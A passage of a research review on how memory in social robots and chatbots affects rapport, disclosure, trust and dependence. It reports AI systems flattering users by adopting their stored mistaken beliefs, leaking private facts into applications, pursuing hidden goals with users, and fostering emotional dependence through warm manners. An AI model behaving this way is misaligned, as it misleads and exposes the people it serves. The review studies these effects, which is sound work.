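Snackbot made some participants uncomfortable when it commented on their snack choices or missed deliveries. After it observed that one participant always ordered Reese's Cups, the participant felt exposed as "the one ordering all the junk food". The remarks were accurate, but they caused discomfort because Snackbot made them aloud at an office door, where colleagues could hear. Participants told the researchers that they had no privacy concerns about the topics Snackbot used, so they seem to have been bothered more by embarrassment than by surveillance.

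Coworkers also compared what the robot said to each of them. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) describes a participant who felt a little jealous when Snackbot praised a neighbour for always being in her office. Such comparisons arise only when people share a robot, and they make the experiment harder to interpret because part of the effect may have come from having an audience.

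The same interviews contain some of the clearest signs of attachment in this group of studies. Participants said the initial excitement wore off after two or three visits, yet some arranged their afternoons around the deliveries. One ran out of a meeting with the boss after hearing the robot in the corridor. Another was "always sad" to miss a visit. If the two Snackbot papers use the same letters for the same participants, this second participant was in the group that heard no personalised remarks, and had wished the robot's conversation were more personal. Food deliveries three times a week may be enough to produce that feeling, even if the robot remembers nothing. About a quarter of the participants did not want the social talk, and one described the robot as an ATM for snacks.

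### Why shared history is hard to use

A robot that draws on past conversations has more to get right than one that keeps count of snacks. For *Challenges in Exploiting Conversational Memory in Human-Agent Interaction*, Campos, Kennedy and Lehman (2018) of Disney Research put a robot head with a projected face in an office for 14 days over three weeks. The robot only chatted. Twenty-eight people, whom it identified by the radio tags they wore, had 474 conversations with it. The researchers asked them to treat it as a colleague they knew only slightly.

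Both versions of the robot stored every conversation. One was designed to return to topics it had discussed with the same person before, and the other was designed to avoid them. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using memory and did not test a robot without it. The two groups gave similar ratings of their satisfaction, the robot's competence, and how repetitive they found the conversations.

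One reason is that the two robots behaved less differently than the researchers intended. A robot has no shared past to bring up on the first day, and both versions prioritized making sense over following their strategy. In the first two weeks, the robot that was supposed to bring up the shared past did so in fewer than half of its turns.

When the robot went back to an earlier conversation, people often changed the subject. The share of these clashes grew from 25% in the first week to 36% in the third. In the first week, people who had more clashes were more likely to agree that the conversation flowed smoothly and that they could talk about anything. Campos and colleagues suggest that these people had steered towards something they preferred, while the others went through the same conversation again.

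The software also had no representation of topics. It grouped sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could return to a conversation about films but could not add to it. Someone who asks a colleague about last week's film usually wants to know whether it was good, but a robot that asks for your favourite film again seems to have forgotten your answer.

Finally, the robot never indicated that it was recalling anything. Campos and colleagues note that a user may take a repeated subject as a sign that the robot knows about nothing else. They propose that the robot say that the subject has come up before and that it wants to return to it. Snackbot's remarks made its recall clear, because "this is the fifth time" is hard to mistake for a stock phrase. This may partly explain why a crude log of snack orders had visible effects while a large store of conversation had none, although the two studies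 differ in many other ways.

### Memory at different ages

*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017) describes an earlier experiment at Disney Research with 67 children aged 4 to 10. Each child had four short conversations with a robot called PIPER, between games in other rooms, during a single session of about an hour. A hidden operator moved the robot's body and interpreted what the children said.

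The control version of PIPER had no memory, so it had to ask which activity the child had just finished. A second version welcomed the child back and referred to the activity by name. A third also offered opinions that matched the child's, and in the last conversation it guessed which game had been the child's favourite. It based this guess on ratings that the children had entered after each game, out of the robot's sight, so it appeared to remember things that nobody had told it.

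Leite and colleagues conclude that older and younger children reacted differently to memory. Among those aged 7 to 10, liking for PIPER rose most with the third version, from 3.91 to 4.46 out of 5. Among those aged 4 to 6, it rose only with the version that had no memory, from 4.14 to 4.64. But in each age group, the children whose liking rose most had also started lowest, after a first conversation that was identical for everyone except for the farewell. By the end, all the groups were close together, between 4.31 and 4.64. With only about a dozen children in each group, the pattern could reflect chance differences in how much they liked PIPER at the start.

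The children also gave stickers to the robots they had met that day. Nine of the 22 children in the control group gave PIPER the sticker for the smartest robot, as did 13 of the 22 who met the second version and 16 of the 22 who met the third. The paper treats this difference as significant, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 on the usual calculation, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

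In the last conversation, children of all ages responded happily more often when PIPER guessed their favourite game (36% of the key moments) than when the second version asked for it (16%), although neither figure differed reliably from the 21% in the control group. Leite and colleagues think that small signs of familiarity matter mostly to older children, while a remark that makes the robot seem to know something important about a child works at any age. But in a tutoring experiment they cite, students liked an artificial tutor less when it referred to an earlier session, even though they did better.

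An hour is also too short for a robot's novelty to wear off completely, and Leite and colleagues caution that repeated conversations are not necessarily long-term.

### Two months with Hero

In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022), 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10, had five conversations over two months with a small humanoid robot called Hero. Each conversation lasted about 15 minutes. Three professional writers helped write the dialogue, which included a continuing story about Hero's training for the Robot Olympics. The robot ran without an operator.

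From the second session onwards, Hero personalised its conversations with 24 of the children about once a minute, using what each child had told it. It greeted each of them by name and with a secret handshake the child had invented. If a child had said she liked sheep, Hero would mention sheep later. It chose some topics to suit her interests, and her decisions in the story carried over to the next session. With the other 22 children, Hero waved, spoke of animals in general and chose topics at random. The conversations were equally long in both groups.

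After three sessions, the two groups felt equally close to Hero. Their ratings differed only after the fifth and final session, when children whose Hero had a memory rated their willingness to continue at a median of 4.8 out of 5. The median was 4.3 for the others, whose interest had dropped since the start. The first group rated closeness at 3.95 and the second at 3.41. Two children whose Hero had no memory had left after three sessions because they preferred to do schoolwork. Excluding them from the analysis probably made interest in the robot without memory look higher than it was.

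The children's ratings of closeness to Hero fell by at least half a point in both groups between the third session and the fifth, and memory only made the fall smaller. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children may at first rate the friendship they hope to have with a robot, and later rate the one they have actually experienced. If so, early questionnaires overstate closeness, and the fall need not mean that the friendship got worse. A study that stopped after three sessions would have found no effect of memory on the children's ratings of closeness or interest, although the two groups' visible reactions to the robot differed from the second session onwards.

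Children smiled more when Hero used its memory. The secret handshake made 44% of them smile, while the ordinary wave made 14% smile. A personal reference had a similar effect (36% against 6%). But only one person coded the smiles, and a handshake set to a pop song is more fun than a wave even if it shows no memory. The children did not say more about themselves to the robot that remembered. However, Hero asked for reasons, such as why chilli was a favourite pizza topping, and most children gave short factual answers, so the study was unlikely to detect greater openness.

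### Facts that were nine months old

*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, tested what happens to such a relationship after a long gap. A robot taught children multiplication through anecdotes about its invented past jobs. As a dishwasher, for instance, it had to clean 7 stacks of 14 plates. The children had three sessions within a week. Nine months later, the robot returned to their schools for a fourth session with 113 of them.

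The robot opened the fourth session with 55 of the children by doing their secret handshake and summarizing five things it had stored about their interests. It greeted the other 58 with a wave, said it was nice to see them again and reintroduced itself. The first group felt more remembered. Their median rating of the relationship was 3.8 out of 4, compared with 3.6 in the other group, which was only just statistically significant. The broader test, covering both phases of the study, showed no reliable difference between the groups.

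The stored facts helped less with the mathematics. After the first week, children whose anecdotes matched their interests were more interested in them than the other children were in theirs, but this difference had disappeared after the break. About 60% of the personalised anecdotes in the fourth session relied on information from nine months earlier, and Ligthart and colleagues suspect that some of it was out of date.

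They also raise the possibility that some facts had never mattered to the children. A child who is asked for her favourite wild animal will name one even if she doesn't care much about animals. She may enjoy hearing it back a day later but not recognise it after nine months. No update rule would fix this, because the answer was accurate when the software stored it and may still be. The researchers recommend that a robot check what it has stored, particularly after a long break, without turning the conversation into an interview. One child whose robot had no memory saw the lack of memory as a chance to tell it something more current.

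### When robots recognise the wrong person, or nobody

The clearest recent evidence on whether robots recognise returning users comes from *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 12 days of service and 148 orders from a coffee robot at Johns Hopkins University. The robot used language models to talk to customers. It summarised each conversation and filed the summary under the email address the customer typed on a touchscreen. The researchers chose not to store people's faces because they were concerned about consent and data storage in a public place.

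Fifteen customers made 40 return visits between them, and the robot recognised them on 16 of those visits. It also made one false match, because a customer entered someone else's address. Many people didn't bother to give real details, and 28% of orders carried a nonsense name or only initials. The most frequent customer came on 12 days and typed different gibberish each time, so the robot never recognised them.

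That customer kept coming anyway, presumably for the coffee. Customers did talk less when they returned, with the robot responding to a median of six remarks on a first visit and to fewer than one on a return visit. Pineda and colleagues did not compare versions with and without memory, and three people made more than half of the return visits, so the drop can't be attributed to failed recognition. There is still a trade-off, because a robot that relies on what people type will often fail to recognise them, while one that recognises faces must keep a record of faces.

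People sometimes react to a robot's errors in unexpected ways. Snackbot once asked for a woman by name at another participant's door. Her colleagues already believed, wrongly according to the logs, that the robot talked to her the most, and they took the mistake as proof that it had a crush on her. In Leite and colleagues' experiment, PIPER sometimes guessed the wrong favourite game. None of these studies introduced errors on purpose, so they can't show how much harm a false memory does. The stakes were also low, since nobody had told Snackbot about anything that mattered to them as much as Biscuit mattered to his owner.

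People can also feel remembered by a robot that has no memory of them. Among the children whom Ligthart and colleagues interviewed after the nine-month break, 19% of those with the forgetful robot wrongly thought it had recalled their name, interests or handshake. Another 38% felt remembered but couldn't say why, and for some, hearing "nice to see you again" was enough. The Snackbot customers who heard only small talk gave a middling 4.31 out of 7 when asked whether the robot remembered their snack choices. If people in the comparison group believe their robot has a memory, an experiment will underestimate the effect of that belief, although it may still correctly measure what the software adds.

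### Trust in a robot that remembers

Of the studies that varied memory, only *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) asked people directly how trustworthy the robot seemed. Forty-three participants, mostly students, filled in a form about their tastes. A week later, each watched two videos of Kim, a humanoid robot head that ran on a language model. In one video Kim suggested ordering pizza, and in the other it suggested a comfort food the participant had named, such as ramen.

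With memory, ratings of trustworthiness rose from 3.21 to 4.09 out of 7, and ratings of warmth from 3.07 to 3.91. Participants found the two versions about equally creepy, with scores of 4.22 and 4.23 on a scale that combined four such words. When they had to choose, 63% preferred the version with memory, which could be chance in a group of that size. The facts were harmless ones that people had supplied for the study, and nobody talked to the robot. The ratings reflect a first impression of trust, since people had no occasion to rely on Kim. Aschenbrenner and colleagues call for trials over several weeks in which the robot builds its memory from real conversations.

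People notice memory more readily than they feel its social benefits. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 participants compared language-model robots with and without long-term memory. The gains from memory were very large for how well the robots seemed to know participants' preferences and clearly smaller for how natural the conversation felt. Memory may also add less to closeness when there is no robot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people grew closer to a language model over repeated sessions at much the same rate whether or not the model had memory.

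### What the experiments measured

The studies that tested memory vary widely in size and length.

| Study | People | Contact with the robot | Better with memory | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Snackbot | 21 adults | About 9 visits in two months | Talk about oneself, gifts and flattery, cooperation | Closeness, satisfaction, wish to continue |
| Campos and colleagues, office chat | 28 adults | 474 conversations in 14 days | Nothing | Satisfaction, competence |
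| Leite and colleagues, PIPER | 67 children | 4 conversations in an hour | Perceived intelligence (weak evidence) | Overall liking, friendliness |
| Ligthart and colleagues, Hero | 46 children | 5 sessions in two months | Interest, closeness, smiles | Talk about oneself |
| Ligthart and colleagues, maths tutor | 113 children | 4 sessions with a nine-month gap | Feeling remembered, relationship (slightly) | Interest in the anecdotes after the gap |
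| Aschenbrenner and colleagues, Kim | 43 adults | 2 videos | Trustworthiness, warmth | Creepiness, overall preference |

Three of the experiments lasted long enough to study bonds and asked people how close they felt or how good the relationship was. Ratings were higher with memory, by about 27% of the scale's range for Snackbot, 14% for Hero and 7% for the maths tutor. The difference was smaller in the experiments with more participants. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires and participants' ages differed, but this pattern is what one would expect if small studies exaggerated a real but modest effect. Memory therefore probably gives a robot a fairly small advantage in keeping people's interest and goodwill after the novelty has worn off.

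None of these studies measured emotional dependence. The researchers recorded rapport, closeness, engagement and cooperation, all of which they regarded as good outcomes, and did not ask whether anyone found the robot hard to give up or saw less of other people because of it. Dependence was unlikely when people spent a minute with a robot at an office door or fifteen minutes a week with one in a classroom. Companion chatbots are available at any hour, so a small effect in these experiments does not mean that chatbots will also have a small effect.

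Almost as little is known about how users are affected when the robot is taken away. Snackbot's early customers lost the service after two months. Lee and colleagues interviewed every participant at the end, but didn't ask again weeks later who missed it, as Bickmore and Picard had done with Laura. The closest thing to a test is the maths tutor's nine-month absence. Ratings of the relationship were slightly lower afterwards, but Hero's ratings had also fallen between the third and fifth sessions without a long break, so the cause may have been greater familiarity rather than separation. Of the children who did not feel remembered when the tutor came back, most didn't much mind and a few were disappointed. Nobody asked the children how they had felt while it was gone. To find out whether memory makes a loss harder, researchers would have to withdraw a robot that remembers from one group and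 a robot that forgets from another, and compare how much each group missed its robot.

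## CareCall and later chatbots: what memory does to disclosure

CareCall, a telephone service in South Korea, uses a language model to call people who live alone and ask how they are. Unlike Snackbot, which used nothing that people told it, CareCall depends on their answers and keeps notes on them for the next call.

### A weekly call that keeps notes

The technology company Naver developed CareCall, which local governments in South Korea offer to people at risk of dying alone and unnoticed. The country passed a special law to address such deaths in 2020. Most users are middle-aged or older and have low incomes. The system calls each of them once a week and chats for two or three minutes like a social worker. Officials monitor the recordings and contact anyone who seems to be ill or to be eating or sleeping badly. By October 2022, about 6,000 people were receiving the calls.

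The first version of CareCall had no memory. The later version keeps notes on five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places the person visits. It removes notes that are no longer true, such as one about regular clinic visits for leg pain once the treatment has ended.

Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 576 calls to 66 people whose CareCall had memory with 676 calls to 81 people whose CareCall did not, all from each person's first ten weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked for Naver, read the transcripts and counted how often people gave details ("I still have some pain in my legs") rather than bare answers ("I'm not feeling well"). They also interviewed nine people who used the version with memory.

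| Per 100 calls | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details about health problems | 59 | 27 |
| Details about treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Details about meals | 18 | 4 |
| Details about physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Thanks and other appreciation | 88 | 50 |
| Treating the caller as human | 10 | 9 |

People whose CareCall had memory gave more detail overall, but they said less about exercise. Calls last at most 15 exchanges, so a long talk about a bad back leaves little time for anything else. Without memory, CareCall kept asking people with long-standing illnesses whether anything hurt. One woman, who had already explained that she could hardly walk, told it, "You need to stop that. I'm always in pain."

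Different districts used the two versions at different times, and Jo and colleagues did not assign people to them at random. The calls without memory date from spring 2022 and those with memory from that autumn, and ChatGPT came out before the second period ended. The researchers also left 27 people out of the memory group because CareCall had never used its memory with them. Some of these people had probably told it little worth remembering, so leaving them out makes the group look more open than it was. Their exclusion can't explain the whole gap. If all 27 had taken as many calls as the others and given no health details, the group's rate would still have been about 42 per 100 calls.

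An effect of the questions themselves is harder to rule out. The version with memory had extra training on example conversations that put health first, so it may have asked more pointed questions about illness. A chatbot with the same training but no memory might have drawn out some of the same details.

### How one disclosure leads to another

One woman told CareCall in her first call that she had pain all over that was hard to describe. In the third call, CareCall asked about the insomnia she had mentioned, and she said she had had it for about 15 years and her medication no longer worked. By the seventh call she was describing her treatment for asthma. In the tenth, when it asked about her knees, she said she needed a joint replacement and couldn't afford one.

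Her calls suggest a cycle in which someone mentions a problem in passing, the software stores it, and the model asks about it in a later call. The person takes the question as a sign of attention and answers more fully, which gives the software more to store and ask about. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI mental health support, draws a parallel with social penetration theory, a psychological theory that disclosure and intimacy between people grow together through shared experience.

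The call logs are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Each additional use of memory was associated with about 8% more details per call. However, people who say more also give the software more to recall, and both numbers can rise simply because people get used to the calls.

The interviews are better evidence that people felt attended to. One man said he had no one around him and put off errands to be home for the Tuesday call. An 81-year-old woman said that even family can't remember everything, and that the calls felt "more caring than human beings". Both looked forward to the next call, which is a sign of attachment as well as openness.

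Jo and colleagues think people disclosed more mainly because they had a better impression of the caller. Specific questions may also just be easier to answer. "How is your knee?" invites details that "How are you?" does not, whoever is asking. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a second caller, introduced as new, ask questions based on the first caller's notes. If people told the new caller just as much, the feeling of being remembered would matter less than the wording of the questions.

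The cycle stalls when there is nothing new to say. CareCall asked an 86-year-old woman about her back week after week and assured her she would soon feel better, and she kept replying that she was too old for that. It asked someone who had lost most of their teeth how their teeth were. One interviewee wanted it to act as though it knew nothing of his illnesses, because he saw no point in bringing them up. Another found a question about his blood pressure medication too personal, and usually avoided such questions by saying he was all right. He would have preferred it to ask only whether he had taken his medication.

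All these complaints were about accurate memories. The researchers came across only a couple of errors in the logs, such as a toothache that the speech software transcribed as a stomachache, and the interviewees had not noticed any.

### Being told that a chatbot will remember

People may hold back before a chatbot has remembered anything, because they know it will. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, randomly assigned 127 American adults to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a companion that would remember them or as a friendly stranger that would forget. Each person had two short conversations a day apart, one about loneliness and lost relationships and the other about books, music and cooking. Both chatbots asked the same questions.

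When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt less comfortable opening up to the companion (5.2 out of 7) than to the stranger (5.9). When it was about books and music, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people were more eager to keep talking to the companion (5.5 against 4.4). One participant said that safe topics had let them get used to the companion, and that they might have been less open if the first topic had been social connections.

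The stranger also promised that it would forget and so would not judge, and part of its advantage may come from that promise rather than from the lack of memory. People reported being similarly honest whichever chatbot they used. Still, the result adds a condition to the cycle, because a promise to remember can discourage a sensitive disclosure if the chatbot asks for it too early. CareCall, by contrast, usually opened by asking about meals and sleep, and "Have you eaten?" is an ordinary greeting in Korea.

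### Welcome and unwelcome reminders

Once a companion knows a good deal about someone, it has to select what to bring up. Guo and colleagues, who collected the story of the interrupted karaoke, interviewed eight people about times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or raised something unprompted. The interviewees liked it when a companion returned to something they had shared. One was pleased to be asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. Another described a role-play character who put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before, without remarking on it.

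The same people objected when companions acted on old memories at the expense of what was happening now. One companion interrupted a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Another warned a user against cold drinks just after the user had asked for something iced. One interviewee thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood, and another complained that the companion still treated them as guarded, however openly they now spoke.

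Part of the cause is technical. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory software retrieved stored facts even for questions that had nothing to do with them. The models then gave more than twice as much weight per word to the retrieved text as to the user's question. On a test that penalizes irrelevant, repetitive and flattering replies, models scored 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. Some of that drop is built into the test, since a model with no memory can't bring up an irrelevant memory. But the drop also varied with the software. Simple retrieval of old text lowered scores the least, and systems that built summaries and profiles of the user generally lowered them more.

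Telling a model to be careful with memories helps only a little. Guo and colleagues tested instructions that combined a list of checks to make before using a memory with general advice on good conversation. When they compared these instructions with the general advice alone, on two of the five models, the instructions' lead shrank from about 20 percentage points to between 6 and 8. The instructions could also make a model too cautious. In one case, a user wrote that "that thing" was keeping her awake, and the companion had two likely worries on file, a delayed project and a lease. With these instructions, the companion said it couldn't guess and asked her to explain. Both AI judges preferred the ordinary reply, which named the two worries and asked which she meant.

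Interviewees also differed on how much control they wanted over stored memories. One wanted the companion to ask before using one, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete them.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied control over the conversation as a whole. Twenty-two adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day, which pursued goals they didn't know about. When Day kept probing, with lines such as "I want to know more about how that made you feel", some felt pushed. CareCall's follow-up questions about knees and medication are a milder form of this probing. When Day said it was bored and changed the subject, people felt it was taking over.

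Afterwards the researchers showed participants Day's goals and the profiles it had built of them. Some felt more in control, but for others, seeing how the companion worked made it less appealing. Yun and colleagues therefore suggest letting users see this information on request. The study had no group without memory, so it can't show how much of either reaction was due to the stored profiles.

### Memory and flattery

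A companion that stores a user's opinions can also repeat them back to her. Several teams have tested whether stored information worsens sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people even when that makes it less accurate.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They gave five models ten everyday conflicts in which readers of an online forum thought the person asking for advice had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

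| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information about the user | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Unlike the full conversations, the memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the stored facts. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic when given unrelated conversations with no information about the user, so the length of the text alone can have an effect.

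Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to isolating the effect of storage. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief about science, medicine or right and wrong. A model then answered a question on the same point after reading either the whole conversation or only what one of three commercial memory products had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

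On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time after reading the whole conversation, and 18%, 34% and 41% of the time with the memory products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40% with the worst product. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate was 1.1% with the conversation and up to 3.7% with memory.

Extraction seems to be the main cause. Suppose Biscuit's owner had written that human painkillers are safe for dogs, and the companion had explained that they can be poisonous. Software that records only "User believes human painkillers are safe for dogs" keeps the error without the correction. Mem0, the product with the worst result on GPT-5.2, passed on an average of 1.3 such notes per moral question, and whether the assistant had objected in the original conversation made almost no difference. But when the user had admitted the mistake, the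 rate with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by having the software also read the assistant's side of the conversation, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange.

These percentages don't estimate how often companions flatter people, because in the artificial conversations the stored belief was always about the point that the question tested. *PersistBench* reports an even higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models, but its makers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. The profiles in the study by Jain and colleagues came from ordinary student chats, which may be why GPT 5.1 didn't change there while its close successor did in the harsher test. All these models are older than the best ones now available. The tests do show that memory can increase flattery in many models, and that the size of the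 increase depends on how the software writes its notes.

None of this work tested whether people trust flattery more when it comes from a companion that remembers them. That seems likely, because agreement from someone who knows your history sounds like an informed opinion.

### Usefulness, the feeling of being known, and exposure

A single memory can be useful, make someone feel known and expose a private fact. One man called CareCall an answering machine in his fourth call. He began to say more after it asked about his back, and in the ninth call he mentioned that he took psychiatric medication. Remembering this could help CareCall ask more sensible questions later. He chuckled and thanked CareCall, so he seems to have felt at ease. The officials who monitor the calls could also learn about the medication. Users had agreed to the monitoring when they signed up, but someone talking comfortably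 to a familiar voice may not have the officials in mind.

These effects don't always occur together. CareCall delighted a woman by recalling that her dogs were called Leo and Coco, though the names had no practical use. A companion that leaves peanuts out of a recipe without saying why is useful but doesn't make anyone feel known. Usefulness also depends on whether the stored information is right, because memory can carry both a user's mistakes and her knowledge into a model's answers. When the user in the artificial conversations held a correct view, memory corrected 72% to 87% of a model's wrong answers on the moral questions.

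A companion can expose a user's personal facts without either benefit, particularly when it also writes letters and forms. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes CIMemories, a test that gives a model a file of personal facts and a task such as applying for a bank loan. The model fails if it includes something that doesn't belong in the application, such as the applicant's medical history. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), leading models failed in this way on up to 69% of the stored facts. *Privacy Collapse* adds that further training meant to make a model more helpful can worsen the problem, so that the model mentions, for example, an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

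A model's writing can reveal a fact about a user without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving a model 15 facts about a user and having it write routine text. The researchers then tried to tell from the text whether the model had been given a particular fact. For some facts they did better than chance, even though the text never mentioned them, because the facts had influenced what the model wrote.

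### Which comparisons can isolate memory

Showing that memory changes how people behave requires random assignment. Cox and colleagues used random assignment, but they varied only what people believed about the chatbot's memory. Their chatbots followed the same list of questions whatever people had said the day before. Jo and colleagues studied a functioning memory system in real use, but their two groups also differed in place, time and how the model was trained. Their study makes it plausible that memory increases disclosure, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The interviews by Guo and colleagues and by Yun and colleagues show how people can react to a reminder or a stored profile, but can't show what they would have felt without it.

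The tests of flattery support a different kind of causal claim. Researchers can give one model the same question many times and change only what it reads beforehand, so any difference in the replies must come from that change. Bensal and colleagues and Hu and colleagues can therefore say that adding memory software altered the replies, but their tests don't show how the altered replies affect users.

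A better trial would give everyone the same companion, randomly assign its memory to be on or off, keep the topics and number of questions equal, and run for several months. It would count what people disclosed and ask separately whether the companion was useful, whether they felt known, and whether it had raised something they wished it hadn't. It would also follow up with people after the trial ended. *Remembering Is Not Enough* notes that few studies of AI in mental health do this, and that those that did saw earlier improvements shrink or disappear. Teenagers would need a separate trial because their overreliance on chatbots raises different questions.

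## Trials of emotional dependence on chatbots

Some CareCall users looked forward to their weekly call, but nobody tested whether they would have found the calls hard to give up. In 2025, several teams followed chatbot users for weeks to see whether they became dependent.

### Assigned use and chosen use

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran one of the first large trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. (This is a different Fang from the one who worked on ZifaMem.) They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about anything, a daily personal prompt or a daily impersonal prompt. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on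 the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. However, participants could use the chatbot for more than the required five minutes, and those who chose to talk for longer tended to be lonelier, see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot.

Only the first result is based on random assignment. If the engaging voice had a strong effect on dependence, the groups would have differed in dependence. The link between longer use and loneliness could mean that long conversations make people lonelier or that lonely people talk for longer, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

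Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, add that the links with longer use were small and that the MIT trial had no comparison group without the chatbot. Across all conditions combined, people became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with others, but both changes might have happened without the chatbot.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who had already chosen a companion and followed them for a longer period. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and they later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information with them.

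At the second survey, people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. These links are weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) above the average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. The associated difference in well-being was only about 0.02. All three measurements also came from the same survey, so a bad year could have led people to see friends less, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

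### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner much more strongly. Most of them worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used Llama 3.1, a language model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and alter. The model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector. Adding it to the others makes the model seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. They could also add or subtract half of the vector, or leave it out, which gave them five settings.

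At the warm settings, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences, showed an interest in users and told them more about itself over time. Users can often talk a model out of a personality that an operator describes in its prompt, but the steered model's manner barely changed when the researchers simulated users who tried this.

In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults joined the main trial, and 1,820 completed it. They talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the conversation topic (either personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the model had memory.

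Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues measured both. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions had lost some of their novelty, and people had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

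To measure wanting, the researchers asked people every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average, and the gap grew slightly over the month. Sadness rose in all groups, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some may have been sorry to lose the pay of £12 an hour, but that would have applied equally to every version, so it can't explain the gap between them.

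At the end, the researchers said they would shut down the servers and offered each person a last conversation to say goodbye. Although this took time and earned no extra money, 44% accepted. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as in a parallel study of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to warm versions as to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

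Liking and attachment both peaked at the dial's moderately warm setting and fell at the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median model from 2025 was a little over half as warm as the setting that produced the most attachment. The scores had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, so models released since then may be closer to that setting.

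### How many people became dependent

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at stopping had risen or fallen over the month. They found that 23% liked the model less but were sadder to stop, which they describe as a signal of dependency. The warm versions produced about one more such case for every 23 people than the cold ones did. Discussing personal matters with a warm version produced one more for every 11 people than discussing politics with a cold one.

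The 23% is easy to misread because it reflects only the direction of each change, not its size. Sadness rose for about two thirds of participants, partly because the study was ending, so anyone in that group whose enthusiasm had dipped even a little would count as showing signs of dependency. The differences between versions are better evidence, since the study ended for everyone. They suggest that a warm manner pushes some people towards dependence. The trial didn't require anyone to try to cut down, so it can't show how many would have found that difficult.

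The month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, but that difference shrank over the weeks. Those who talked about their feelings ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. Comparison with the people who had only one session suggests that this was because talking about politics helped somewhat, rather than because talking about feelings did harm.

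### What memory added

For half the participants, another model summarised each conversation, and the software gave these summaries to the chatbot with an instruction to use them. These participants scored the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the group without the summaries.

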